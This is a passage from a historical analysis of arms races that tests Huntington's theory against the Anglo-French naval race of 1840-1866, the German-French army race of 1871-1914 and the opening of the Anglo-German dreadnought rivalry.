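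Emery-Xu and colleagues left out war and bargaining, partly because they thought the prize in such a race might be too large and sudden for states to divide. Powell's work suggests that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds as the contest but without its losses and expense. The loser would have to accept the result, so this again depends on whether states can commit themselves.

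### What is left of Huntington's argument

In these models, a temporary lead in quality can cause war, though Huntington found it reassuring that such leads never last. Suppose A has the new weapon and a 70 percent chance of winning, but expects B to match it next year and reduce that chance to 40 percent. A is then the declining state. With the same costs of war and concern for the future as before, war is worth 0.56 to A and peace at most 0.54. If the lead keeps passing from one side to the other, each in turn could have a reason to attack.

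The danger disappears if each invention changes the odds only a little. Suppose production starts slowly, so that the new weapon raises A's chance of winning only from 40 to 50 percent. Then Δ(1 − d) is 0.08, well below the 0.2 lost by fighting, and neither A's gain nor its later loss is worth a war. So the production delays that Huntington emphasised do more to keep the peace than parity does. Intense research between equals may bring the next invention sooner, but that need not be dangerous if the invention arrives in small numbers or cannot prevent retaliation.

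Huntington thought that a race in technology might be "a most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union. The models support this only where neither government expects the next invention to be decisive. Expecting a decisive invention can cause a war even if the expectation is wrong, because a government's decision to attack depends on what it believes its rival will soon be able to do.

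## Britain and France at sea, 1840 to 1866: shell guns, steam and ironclads

The naval rivalry between Britain and France was one of Huntington's main examples of a race in technology. For nearly a century France had accepted a navy about two-thirds the size of Britain's. In 1841, when the two governments were quarrelling over Syria, Tahiti and Spain, France abruptly raised the number of its seamen almost to the British level. The race that followed stopped and restarted over twenty-five years, while both navies changed from sail to steam and from wood to iron. It ended without a war, with France back at about two-thirds of British strength.

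### Shell guns

French planners had long known that they were unlikely to win a race in numbers. In 1817 they copied an American idea from the War of 1812 and designed frigates that were larger and more heavily armed than the standard British ones, according to Shipscribe's *Introduction* to the French navy of the period.

In *Nouvelle force maritime* (1821), the artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans promised to cancel out the strength of the existing big-ship navies by giving very small ships the power to destroy the largest. The strength of a navy then lay in its ships of the line, large wooden vessels with rows of cannon along both sides. The cannon fired solid shot, which killed sailors and brought down masts but rarely sank a ship. Armies had fired explosive shells for centuries, but navies feared setting fire to their own ships.

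*The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) describes Paixhans's plan for France to bore out guns of the usual weight to a larger calibre, fire shells from them on a flat path, and put a few of them on fast steamers with crews of 30 to 50 men. Paixhans expected Britain to copy the guns, so he wanted his ships to have metal armour. He thought France would still gain, because the new ships would be cheaper than ships of the line and would need few experienced sailors, so Britain's large seafaring population would no longer decide who ruled the sea. This goes beyond Huntington's levelling by invention, because it would have devalued Britain's sailors as well as its old ships.

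The French navy began trials of the guns in 1824 and adopted them throughout the fleet in 1837, but it did not adopt the small ships. Britain adopted the guns in 1839. Both navies put them on ordinary ships of the line, so the balance of numbers did not change, but every wooden ship was now easier to destroy. The Russian navy demonstrated this at Sinope, where its shells destroyed a Turkish fleet shortly before Britain and France entered the Crimean War.

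### Paddles and propellers

The first steam warships had paddle wheels and were little threat to a ship of the line. In the British *Gorgon*, begun in 1835, the engines and a full load of coal made up about 40 percent of the ship's weight. The wheels left less room for guns along the sides and could be disabled by one well-placed shell. A paddle steamer therefore had to rely on a few heavy guns at long range. When a crew from the Royal Navy's gunnery school fired at a stationary target 3,000 yards away in ideal weather, only about one shot in ten hit. The paddle steamer did not make the sailing ship of the line obsolete, so by Jennings's test it was not a new weapon generation.

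The screw propeller worked under water, where shot could not reach it, and left the ship's sides free for guns. Two inventors patented versions in 1836, and by 1845 the British navy had tested a propeller ship against a paddle steamer in a tug-of-war, which the propeller ship won convincingly. Britain sometimes moved first in the race with France. In 1846 its navy fitted engines to two existing ships of the line, which Breemer calls the first of their kind in the world.

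In 1850 France then launched the *Napoléon*, the first battleship designed from the start to use steam as its main power. It had 92 guns, and Huntington judged it significantly superior to anything the British could send against it. Britain launched its own purpose-built steam battleship, the *Agamemnon*, in 1852.

France concentrated on the new type and caught up quickly. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France 45. By 1858, on Huntington's figures, each country had 29 steam ships of the line, although Britain still had 35 sailing ones to France's 10. The naval historian Fuller, however, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* (2003), gives the British a "precarious edge" in 1858, and another, Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* (1998), writes that France had nearly equalled the British.

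By 1861 Britain had regained almost exactly its old 3 to 2 lead over France, with 53 steam ships of the line afloat to France's 35. Britain had more shipyards, more money and more old sailing ships, which could be fitted with engines. Most of the vessels on which the British navy spent about £1 million in 1859-60 were such conversions. An invention helps the weaker side less when the stronger side can upgrade its existing equipment.

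### Armour

During the Crimean War, when the two countries were allies, the French emperor Napoleon III persuaded the British to join him in building floating batteries, slow steam vessels with a few heavy guns behind iron plates. In October 1855 three French batteries joined an attack on a Russian fort at Kinburn on the Black Sea. Shells struck their four-inch armour many times without doing noticeable damage, and the batteries' guns silenced the fort.

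Lambert thinks armour's most important effect was on forts and harbours. Difficult waters and large forts had protected naval dockyards from ships under sail. A steamer could manoeuvre close to the shore, and an armoured one could stay there and fight until the fort surrendered. Britain built and repaired its fleet in a few dockyards, chiefly Portsmouth, and these were now open to direct attack.

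In March 1858 France ordered its first three seagoing ironclads. The lead ship, the *Gloire*, had a wooden hull with iron plates about 4½ inches thick from end to end, and carried 36 guns. Its designer, Dupuy de Lôme, who had also designed the *Napoléon*, promised that one such ship in a fleet of wooden ones would be like a lion in a flock of sheep. France launched the *Gloire* in November 1859 and had it in service by August 1860.

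Britain ordered the *Warrior* in May 1859, launched it in December 1860 and completed it in October 1861, fourteen months after the *Gloire*. The *Warrior* was nearly twice as large and had an iron hull. Its designers armoured only 56 percent of the hull because they wanted a fast ship that could serve anywhere in the world and feared that too much armour would make it unstable. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, complained that it was "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War".

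At first no gun in service could do much damage to an ironclad, and within about ten years the wooden ship of the line had disappeared. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, was slow to accept this change. France had stopped laying down wooden battleships by 1856, but Britain ordered three more in 1859, and in 1861 the Admiralty made the largest request for timber in its history. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for designing British warships, regarded ironclads as a special type that would not replace battleships.

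Britain's unfinished wooden battleships turned out to be useful. Nine were on the slipways in 1861, most with engines ready, and the dockyards eventually turned seven of them into ironclads. The first, the *Royal Oak*, was complete by May 1863. France did not finish any of the ships that the *Royal Oak* was meant to match until 1865.

Armour was invulnerable only briefly. In late 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth fired a 70-pound shot through a target built like the *Warrior*'s side, and by 1865 new ships needed six or seven inches of iron. Breemer reckons that from then on guns outmatched the heaviest armour afloat, so each new battleship could be sunk by guns like those it carried.

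### Who was ahead, and for how long

In the table, the figures for ironclads in service come from the completion dates in Lambert's list of ships, and the others are Huntington's.

| Date | Ships counted | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 |
| 1861 | Steam ships of the line afloat | 53 | 35 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or building | 7 | 15 |
| End of 1862 | Ironclads in service | 4 | 6 |
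| End of 1863 | Ironclads in service | 5 | 6 |
| End of 1864 | Ironclads in service | 9 | 6 |
| End of 1865 | Ironclads in service | 10 | 11 |
| 1866 | Ironclads, including small ones | 19 | 13 |

Huntington's ironclad totals agree with the other evidence. France had laid down 15 ironclads by the end of May 1861, according to Lambert's dates. An Admiralty minute of 23 May, which Fuller quotes, lists seven British ironclads, including one the dockyard had not yet begun. Huntington's figures for 1866 match Lambert's list if three small British ships and one French cruiser are counted. Without them, the count is 16 to 12.

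France's lead of 15 ironclads to 7 was less alarming than it looks, because nearly all of these ships were unfinished. In May 1861 France had one ironclad in service and Britain had none. Britain ordered eight more between May and September, which brought its total, including ships on order, to 15 against 16 for France.

France's lead in finished ironclads was largest in the summer of 1862, when it had five to Britain's two, and six for a few weeks. Britain was ahead by the end of 1864. France drew level again in 1865, when several ships from its 1860 programme entered service together, and then fell behind for good.

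Innovation therefore brought the French and British navies to rough equality twice. Steam had done so by 1858, but the equality was gone within three years. Armour did so again from about 1860 to 1865. Both times France had concentrated on the new type of ship before Britain did, and Britain then built its way back to a lead of about 3 to 2. This is close to the earlier shipbuilding example, where a two-year head start gave the weaker side only a temporary lead. To stay level, France would have needed another major invention in the mid-1860s, when it was cutting back its naval programme.

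Breemer goes further and argues that the balance after Britain responded was worse for France than before the *Gloire*. The ship counts do not show this. In 1858 France had 61 percent as many ships of the line of all kinds as Britain (39 to 64), and in 1866 it had 68 percent as many ironclads. But the British ironclads had heavier guns, and many had iron hulls, which lasted longer than wooden ones.

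### Did Britain lose command of the sea?

Huntington quotes a British military historian as saying that for a short time "supremacy at sea passed from Britain to France". He dates French superiority or parity in ironclads to between 1860 and 1865.

Lambert rejects this picture of a Britain caught off guard. The British had a design for an ironclad by March 1858, but they had no wish to start a new race. They had the larger fleet, so they stood to lose most from a new type of ship. They also had far more industry, and could expect to overtake France whenever they needed to. Walker wrote openly that it was not in Britain's interest to adopt any important change in warships until foreign navies forced it to, but that it then had to respond "without a moment's delay". Today this would be called a fast-follower strategy, which means letting others innovate first and then quickly copying or matching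 them. The Royal Navy kept to it until Admiral Fisher reversed it with the *Dreadnought*.

Lambert also thinks Napoleon III built his fleet to put pressure on Britain and did not plan to fight. The emperor wanted to redraw the map of Europe, with much of Belgium, Savoy and the Rhineland going to France, and he needed British support. In 1858, at the great new naval base at Cherbourg, he suggested an alliance to Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband. Albert replied that no British statesman would make commitments for the future, and France ordered a fourth ironclad soon afterwards. In 1860 the French ambassador warned that Britain's dockyards would be destroyed if Britain did not support France over the future of two provinces on the Danube.

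The ships fit this reading fairly well. France built them cheaply, mostly with wooden hulls, and a fleet meant to intimidate only has to look capable of fighting. In 1859 France ordered four floating batteries for attacking harbours, which would have been useful against Britain only if France controlled the Channel. The batteries in the 1860 programme were for defending French ports, which suggests that the French navy no longer expected to control it.

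According to Lambert, the race effectively ended for financial reasons. In December 1861 Napoleon III gave up the right to raise extra funds without consulting the legislature. He had opened a special credit of 100 million francs (about £4 million) for the ten ironclads of the 1860 programme, which then took until 1865 to 1867 to complete.

Fuller doubts that the British were so calm. In early 1861 the naval members of the Admiralty's board warned that France might have enough ironclads to command the Channel by the spring of 1862. Fuller thinks this was a sincere professional judgement, not a political manoeuvre. The board's senior naval officer argued that "a wrong decision" might help to postpone a war, because clear French superiority could tempt France to act. Breemer quotes Sir John Pakington, the minister who ordered the *Warrior*, as "mortified and vexed" that Britain had lost ground.

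Fuller also shows that following was slow and difficult. The largest British ironclads were long-range ships, although the danger was in the Channel, and no dock outside England could take them. Private shipyards ran late and over budget. The *Northumberland* was due to be ready for launch in February 1863 but was not launched until April 1866. By December 1862 the officer in charge of the programme had concluded that the navy could place "no reliance whatever" on private builders. Fuller's later book, *Empire, Technology and Seapower*, extends the argument to the whole navy and disputes accounts of it as all-powerful and self-assured.

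Lambert and Fuller also give different impressions of British guns. Lambert writes that by the end of 1863 the French fleet had lost its value as a threat, because a new British gun could pierce any French armour and French guns could not pierce British armour. But Fuller quotes a letter of October 1864 in which Palmerston admitted that, apart from a few experimental guns, British ships and forts had nothing that could pierce iron plates. Lambert's claim is much more accurate for guns on the testing ground than for those in the fleet.

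According to Lambert, Hamilton takes a third position in *Anglo-French naval rivalry 1840-1870*, concluding from work in the French archives that the French were interested in attacking the dockyards but would never have dared to invade. Lambert finds this the most convincing case for regarding the French fleet as a fundamental challenge to British security, but he does not share that view. He and Hamilton disagree less than this suggests, because the fleet could put pressure on Britain only if the British believed it could destroy their dockyards.

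On balance, Huntington is right about parity in ironclads, but "supremacy" is too strong. Until January 1862 France had only one ironclad at sea. The French lead peaked at three or four ships, and Britain had dozens of wooden steam battleships that it was prepared to sacrifice. In May 1860 the Duke of Somerset, who headed the Admiralty, told Palmerston that in a war Britain must destroy the French navy, even if that meant losing its own ships and men, and have a second fleet ready to replace the first.

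Lambert's claim that Britain could have outbuilt France at any time is plausible, since Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron. But the race did not fully test the claim. British private yards were struggling, and Britain regained its lead partly because the French programme slowed even more.

### What it cost

To show that a race in technology need not raise military budgets, Huntington gave British naval spending as £12.8 million for 1859 and less than £11 million for 1867. Lambert prints a different series, in millions of pounds:

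| 1859 | 1860 | 1861 | 1862 | 1863 | 1864 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 10.9 |

By these figures, naval spending rose by more than 60 percent in two years as Britain responded to the French ironclads. It then fell, but in 1865 it was still a third higher than in 1859. Huntington's starting figure is much closer to the peak than to the level before the ironclad race began. The two sources may use different accounting years, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because Lambert's figure for 1860 is also well below £12.8 million.

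The ironclads account for little of the increase. Britain ordered about four a year for a total of roughly £1 million, and the wooden ships they replaced would have cost at least £600,000. The difference is at most £400,000 a year, out of an average naval budget of about £11 million. Lambert attributes the high spending mainly to the crews of large squadrons in China, North America and elsewhere. The small difference in cost supports Huntington's view that new weapons are paid for largely by giving up old ones, but not his use of the total budget as evidence, since the total depended mostly on other things.

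The public did feel a burden. In 1859 the chancellor of the exchequer, William Gladstone, raised income tax from about 2 percent to nearly 4 percent to cover a deficit caused by defence. The government also planned to spend £10 to £11 million on forts around the dockyards. These forts were a cost of the new technology too, because armoured steamers had made the old defences inadequate. The naval budget does not include the forts, so naval spending alone understates what the race cost.

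Gladstone fought this spending in the cabinet for six years. His ally Richard Cobden, a leading free-trader, proposed a treaty to limit both navies. Palmerston refused, saying it would "shackle the free action and discretion of England". The side that could afford the race saw no need for an agreement, as happened again at the first Hague peace conference.

### Panics without a war

The British public had invasion panics in 1847-48, 1851-53 and 1859-61, although Huntington expected a race in technology to leave most people uninvolved. During the last panic, thousands of civilians joined volunteer rifle companies and the government issued them with rifles.

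Part of the alarm was deliberate. According to Lambert, the army talked up the danger of invasion because it wanted new fortifications. Palmerston encouraged the fear, which he half shared, because it persuaded Parliament to pay for defences. Cobden accused him of this at the time in his pamphlet *The Three Panics*. The forecasts were too high. In February 1861 Somerset feared that France would have sixteen ironclads by the next summer, but it never had more than six in service before 1865.

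A race in technology can therefore frighten the public as much as a race in numbers. The panics are still consistent with the weaker claim that this fear need not lead to war. The British wanted protection, and Palmerston could offer them ships and forts. Little of the work on the forts was finished when he died in October 1865, so Lambert believes it was the decision to build them that deterred France, by showing British resolve. The forts would also have protected the dockyards, whose destruction was the one gain that could have made a surprise attack worthwhile.

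Britain and France also had reasons for peace that had little to do with the kind of race they were in. They had no dispute worth a war. Britain wanted mainly to keep Europe as it was, and its active interests were overseas, where Russia and the United States worried it more than France did. France had to assume that the German states would take advantage of a war with Britain. Britain and France had recently fought Russia together, and in January 1860 they signed a commercial treaty that Cobden had negotiated. Gladstone pointed out that if France had wanted to attack, it had missed better opportunities, such as the Indian Mutiny of 1857, when much of the British army was far away.

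France also did not try to hide its programme. British officials had detailed drawings of the new French ships and regular reports from the dockyards, so Somerset could wait for the *Warrior*'s trials before he ordered many more ships. In June 1861 the naval attaché in Paris reported no extraordinary activity in French yards. With poorer information, the British government might have believed its worst forecasts.

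According to models of preventive war, one side might have been tempted to attack at two moments. In early 1861 the British navy expected to be weaker a year later. In the summer of 1862 France was ahead in ironclads and could see it would soon fall behind. Neither government seems to have come close to war at either point. Britain expected its weakness to pass, so it had little to gain from fighting early. France had a lead of only a few ships, no quarrel in which to use them and, since December 1861, less money to build more. Because ironclads took years to build, neither country could turn a new design into a decisive advantage before the other responded.

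## The German and French armies, 1871 to 1914: a race in numbers

France began rebuilding its army almost immediately after losing the war of 1870-71 to Germany. For much of the next four decades the two countries competed mainly in trained soldiers, and Huntington thought their rivalry was probably the best example of a race in numbers. The main measures were the size of each peacetime army and the number of reservists it could recall in an emergency. The first round of the race slackened in the mid-1890s without a war, and a second began in 1911 and ended in the First World War.

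A conscript army trains young men for a few years and then sends them home as reservists. If a country takes 200,000 recruits a year and keeps them for three years, it has 600,000 soldiers in peacetime and gains 200,000 reservists a year. If it cuts service to two years and takes 300,000 recruits a year, the peacetime army stays the same size but the reserve grows 50 percent faster. Lengthening service without taking more recruits enlarges the peacetime army but trains no extra reservists.

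### The army laws of 1880 to 1893

The German army bill of 1880 added 25,000 men. Its preamble cited "far-reaching military reforms" outside Germany and warned that the enemy would gain too great an advantage in numbers. In 1886 France's new war minister, General Georges Boulanger, made speeches that hinted at a war of revenge. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, claimed that the French army was already stronger, called an election on the issue and got another increase in 1887.

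The French law of 1889 cut service from five years to three but removed many exemptions, so the share of each year's recruits serving the full term was to rise from half to 70 percent. According to Stevenson, the government publicly defended the law as a way to share the burden of service more equally, though it also wanted as many trained men as possible. Germany responded by enlarging its army slightly in 1890 and then, in 1893, by its largest increase yet. Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, defended the 1893 law by pointing to the growing strength of France and Russia. Like Bismarck, he had to call an election, and parliament accepted more recruits in return for cutting service to two years.

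Between the mid-1880s and the mid-1890s, Germany's peacetime army grew from 427,000 to 557,000 men and its army budget doubled. Russia meanwhile raised its garrison in Poland from 227,000 to 610,000, so Germany was racing Russia as well as France.

### Why the first round faded

In the 1870s and 1880s, German generals already wanted to fight before their rivals became stronger. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the General Staff, recommended preventive war against France in 1875 and against Russia in 1887. Bismarck overruled him both times, with the emperor's support.

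Germany also had no clear way to win quickly. New French fortresses seemed to rule out another rapid invasion, and by 1890 Moltke publicly doubted that quick victories over major powers were still possible. The General Staff later decided to go around the fortresses by invading Belgium, but it did not add this plan to its deployment schedules until after 1905.

France, with its low birth rate, had reached the limit of what its politics and population would bear. Russia became its ally between 1891 and 1894, but both partners were hostile to Britain as well as to Germany, and much of Russia's additional military spending went to Asia. In 1897 Russia and Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, agreed to leave the Balkans as they were. The most serious crises of the 1890s were in Africa and East Asia. Huntington adds that Germany's rulers believed the 1893 law had given them an unsurpassable army,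 so they stopped enlarging it and built a navy.

This outcome supports Huntington's view that a long race in numbers is more likely to end in peace than in war. It also suggests that the number of soldiers did not decide the matter. Germany feared being overtaken, as it would in 1914, but it had no convincing plan of attack and its chancellor refused to act on the fear.

### The laws of 1912 and 1913

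Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 made Germany unusually secure for several years. After 1909, good harvests filled the Russian treasury, and in 1910 the government reorganised its army so it could mobilise faster.

In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, which France regarded as its own sphere, causing a war scare that lasted until October. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, the crisis led the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to rethink arms policy and ask the War Ministry for a larger army. The army law followed in 1912. That October, Serbia and three other Balkan states attacked Turkey. Serbia's gains threatened Austria-Hungary's southern frontier, and Germany prepared a second, much larger army bill.

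The German government presented this bill on 1 March 1913. Sass, in *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*, writes that France and Russia acted at practically the same time. France returned to three years' military service, having adopted two years in 1905.

The table shows the number of soldiers in each peacetime army. The 1889 figures are Stevenson's and the others come from 1914-1918-online.

| Year | Germany | France | Russia |
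|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 468,000 | 489,000 | 926,000 |
| 1904 | 607,000 | 575,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1911 | 613,000 | 594,000 | 1,345,000 |
| 1912 | 646,000 | 612,000 | 1,332,000 |
| 1914 | 811,000 | 850,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) |

The burden of Germany's increase was mainly financial. German army spending rose from £52.1 million in 1912 to £78.3 million in 1913, while France's rose only from £43.4 million to £44.2 million. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) puts Germany's total defence spending, including the navy, at 1,781 million marks in 1912 and 2,406 million in 1913. France also approved a large sum for equipment, but most of the burden fell on its young men, who had to serve an extra year in the army.

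In every year in the table, the French army was within about 5 percent of the German army's size, contrary to Huntington's expectation that a race in numbers would leave one side clearly ahead. France kept up by drafting a larger share of its young men. The threat to this balance came from Russia's growth.

Even so, neither side knew that the two armies were roughly level. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army was ahead by 134,000. These estimates may have included reservists, but they cannot both have been right. The two general staffs agreed about the forces of third countries, yet each overestimated the other's army, even though soldiers are easier to count than the quality of a weapon is to judge.

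### The fear of 1917

In July 1914 Russia's parliament gave final approval to the "Great Programme", which would enlarge the peacetime army by 45 percent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. Russia would also have 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with Germany's 6,004 in 1914. Russia was planning, with French agreement, railways that would carry its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917-18. This threatened the German war plan, which was to defeat France before turning east.

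The figures show why German generals thought 1914 was a good moment for war. In 1911 France and Russia together had about 2 peacetime soldiers for every German or Austro-Hungarian one. The laws of 1912 and 1913 had reduced this ratio to about 1.65 by 1914. If Russia completed its programme and the other armies stayed the same size, it would be about 2.1 in 1917. Reserves and the speed of mobilisation also mattered, and for the moment they favoured Germany too. The French army had just called up two years' recruits at once, so two-thirds of its men were new.

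Moltke's nephew, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, now led the General Staff. In early June 1914 he said, "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." After the war, Bethmann Hollweg admitted that it had been "in a way" a preventive war, because the generals had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Powell's condition for preventive war rests on this reasoning.

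The build-up by Germany's opponents was meant partly to deter Germany, but it also made them less willing to give way. Their caution had ended earlier crises peacefully. In 1905 the French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister rather than resist German demands over Morocco. In 1909 Russia accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, largely because its army was in no condition to fight. By 1911-12, however, the French General Staff was increasingly confident that France and Russia could win a war, and told the Russians so. In July 1914 Russia's war and navy ministers supported a firm policy.

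According to a review by David French quoted by Hoopla, David Herrmann's *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* argues that changes in statesmen's views of their neighbours' military strength between 1904 and 1914 upset the balance. Herrmann thinks the resulting competition made war much more likely in 1914 than it would have been ten years earlier.

Stevenson largely agrees, calling the arms race a necessary but not sufficient condition for the war. He doubts that German leaders enlarged the army to start a general war. In the spring of 1914 they were still considering more railways, more fortresses and further conscription as ways to keep their advantage. The murder of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne that June did not force them to abandon these alternatives.

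### Did the burden push governments to war?

Huntington used the European alliances before 1914 as his example of governments stirring up hostility to justify the cost of an arms race, so the effect should be visible in the race between the German and French armies.

Army bills were linked to hostility because military service was unpopular and governments could expand it only when voters felt threatened. In 1887 Bismarck used Boulanger's speeches to make voters feel threatened. When Caprivi's law required higher taxes on beer, spirits and stock-market deals, the British ambassador reported that Germans' wish to keep up with France outweighed their dislike of paying. But neither episode led to war.

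In the second round, the crises came before the large increases in the army's cost and size. Germany spent £47.0 million on its army in 1908 and £46.9 million in 1911, and the number of soldiers had barely changed since 1904. A growing army burden therefore cannot explain why Germany confronted France over Morocco in 1911. In Stevenson's view, nationalist feeling also grew mainly because of the crises. The German Defence League, founded in 1912, gained 360,000 affiliated members, yet even the 1913 law gave it less than it wanted.

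Governments also wanted larger armies to use as threats. Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers' attempts to deter and coerce one another drove the race, and that leaders saw build-ups as opportunities as well as dangers. Supporters of the 1912 German law argued that the navy had been a poor means of pressure in the Moroccan crisis and that a stronger army might do better. Russia kept about 350,000 conscripts in uniform beyond their normal term during the Balkan crisis of 1912.

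The public did not demand war as a way out of the arms race. Socialists and progressives in several countries opposed the new laws, and in 1914 French voters moved to the left. President Raymond Poincaré may have feared that the new parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn. Huntington expected an exhausted public to choose between negotiation and war, but French voters could also reduce the burden without either. As a share of national output, that burden was much smaller than in the years before 1939 or during the most intense phases of the Cold War.

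Cost did influence the decision for war, because Germany could no longer afford to keep expanding its army. The 1913 law had required a one-off wealth tax, which passed only with Socialist votes. When Moltke asked for still more men in May 1914, the left refused further taxes on consumption, and the right was protesting against the taxes on wealth. France, Russia and Britain could raise more money with less political difficulty. Germany was like Huntington's runner, who reaches for a gun when he is about to fall behind. But its leaders reached this conclusion in private, without being forced to by an angry public.

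The first round had been expensive too. Stevenson finds that domestic resistance restrained both sides about equally in the 1880s and 1890s, but restrained Germany and Austria-Hungary more than their opponents after 1910. Huntington's condition for an arms agreement is that both sides feel the burden about equally. Such a shared burden may also explain how the first round could fade without an agreement.

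### Rifles, guns and railways

France and Germany also competed in technology in both rounds. In 1886 France introduced the Lebel rifle, which fired several shots from a magazine and used smokeless powder, so it did not reveal the soldier's position. Germany had a comparable rifle in 1888 and Russia in 1891. These rifles were a new weapon generation by Jennings's test, and they spread as quickly as Huntington would have expected.

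Field artillery spread more slowly. In the late 1890s France introduced a 75-millimetre gun whose barrel slid back on its carriage after each shot, so the crew could fire again without re-aiming. Germany had such guns by 1908. In the meantime Germany had more field guns in each army corps, 144 to France's 92, and by 1914 it had about 400 heavy 150-millimetre field guns, while France had 104 of similar size. France held its lead for about a decade but did not attack, perhaps because one superior gun could not make up for Germany's other advantages.

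A race in quality could also be expensive. Mahnken and colleagues explain that Tsar Nicholas II proposed the first Hague peace conference partly to avoid a costly race in quick-firing guns. In that race, he feared the cost of replacing weapons rather than adding more.

1914-1918-online gives technology a larger role than Stevenson does. It describes a "quiet" race in weapons that the public hardly noticed because people were watching the number of divisions and battleships. German army spending rose by 28 percent between 1904 and 1911, while the number of soldiers rose by only 1 percent. This is consistent with a race in weapons, although pay and supplies may explain part of the increase in spending. From 1912 to 1914, however, Germany added 165,000 men and France 238,000. Stevenson's label fits these last years, when the danger of war was greatest.

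Railways do not fit neatly into either category. By 1914 they were an old technology, and France and Russia simply planned to build more of them. But faster transport would have brought Russian soldiers to the front before Germany could defeat France, which could change the balance without adding any soldiers. The useful measure in this race was how many soldiers each side could have in place by a certain day.

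Stevenson gives only "mixed endorsement" to the idea that races in numbers are the most dangerous. The round of 1887 to 1893 involved more new technology than that of 1910 to 1914 and ended peacefully, as Huntington would expect. But the race between France and Prussia from 1866 to 1870 involved the most new technology of the three and ended in war. France issued a million rifles that were better than Prussia's, while Prussia bought steel cannon that France failed to match. In July 1870 the elder Moltke thought it better to fight at once than to wait while France found more men and modernised its weapons.

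## Britain, Germany and the Dreadnought, 1898 to 1912

When the race between the German and French armies slackened in the mid-1890s, Germany began to build a battle fleet. In 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, soon to head the Imperial Navy Office, wrote that England was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. Navy laws in 1898 and 1900 then committed Germany to years of battleship building. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, and both countries had to start again with a new type of ship. By 1912, two years before they went to war, Britain had largely won the race that followed.

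### Tirpitz's risk theory

Tirpitz at first wanted less than the parity or superiority that most challengers in arms races seek. His "risk theory" called for a fleet strong enough that Britain, even if it defeated Germany, would lose too many ships to be safe from France and Russia. Huntington thought the theory was wrong because a smaller German fleet was unlikely to do serious damage to a larger British one, and because German shipbuilding pushed Britain towards France and Russia, the powers that Tirpitz expected to exploit British losses. Britain settled its main quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

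Tirpitz also expected to compete cheaply. In a chapter of a book edited by Mahnken and colleagues, the historian Matthew Seligmann writes that Tirpitz meant to confine the race to the number of battleships. Britain had to keep ships all over the world, while German ships needed to fight only in the North Sea, so they could have smaller guns, less fuel and less room for their crews. The plan depended on prices staying fairly stable, and battleship design had changed little since 1894.

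For some years, however, the German fleet would be in what Tirpitz called a "danger zone", large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to defend itself. Germans feared a repeat of 1807, when the British attacked Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. Some senior people in Britain talked of making such an attack on Germany, but the government never seriously considered it.

### A ship that made both fleets obsolete

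The *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns. Earlier British battleships had four and a mix of smaller guns. At long range, gunners correct their aim by watching where their shells fall, which is easier when all the heavy guns are alike. Steam turbines gave the ship a speed of 21 knots, about 3 knots more than most existing battleships, so its captain could usually choose the range at which to fight. Yet the ship was only about 13 percent heavier than the *Lord Nelson*, from the previous year's programme, and by Seligmann's figures cost £1.78 million, compared with £1.54 million.

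Britain had the most to lose from such a ship. Huntington counts 63 older British battleships to 26 German ones, but by 1908 Britain had authorised only 12 dreadnoughts to Germany's 9. Its lead had fallen from 37 ships to 3, and the ratio from 2.4:1 to 1.3:1. Many people in Britain felt that the navy had in effect sunk much of its own fleet. Many Germans welcomed the new ship because Germany could now hope for parity.

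The new design explains only part of this change. In the earlier shipbuilding example, an invention made old ships obsolete but left the difference in building rates unchanged. Hansard's *HC Deb 22 March 1911 vol 23 c561W* (1911), a written answer to Parliament, shows that in 1904-05 Britain spent £13.0 million on new warships and their guns and Germany £4.3 million, a ratio of 3 to 1. If both countries had kept spending those sums on similar ships, Britain's proportional lead in dreadnoughts would have been larger than its lead in older battleships. Instead, by 1908-09 Britain had cut its spending on new ships to £8.5 million and Germany had raised its spending to £7.8 million. The *Dreadnought* made it worthwhile for Germany to try to catch up, but Germany came close only because Britain was building less.

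### Why Fisher moved first

Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the British navy, in 1904. The navy had traditionally let rivals innovate and then outbuilt them, as it did with the ironclads. Fisher had disagreed with this policy since at least 1883, when he urged the navy's chief designer, Nathaniel Barnaby, to make each ironclad better than the last. Barnaby was sceptical because the country with the most money invested in existing ships would lose the most when they became obsolete.

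Fisher thought Britain could replace obsolete ships more easily than its rivals could, because British yards could build more ships and build them faster. A sudden improvement in design would also make obsolete the ships that rivals had already started and could not redesign. Fisher called introducing such improvements "plunging", and wrote that it gave Britain a long lead that was very hard to close.

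There was also good evidence that somebody would soon build such a ship. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American officer proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, finds it inconceivable that Fisher did not know of both. The United States authorised two comparable ships in March 1905, and Huntington believed that Germany was also moving towards building them. If other navies were about to build such ships, Britain would lose the benefit of its old fleet in any case, and its only choice was whether to get a head start on the new one.

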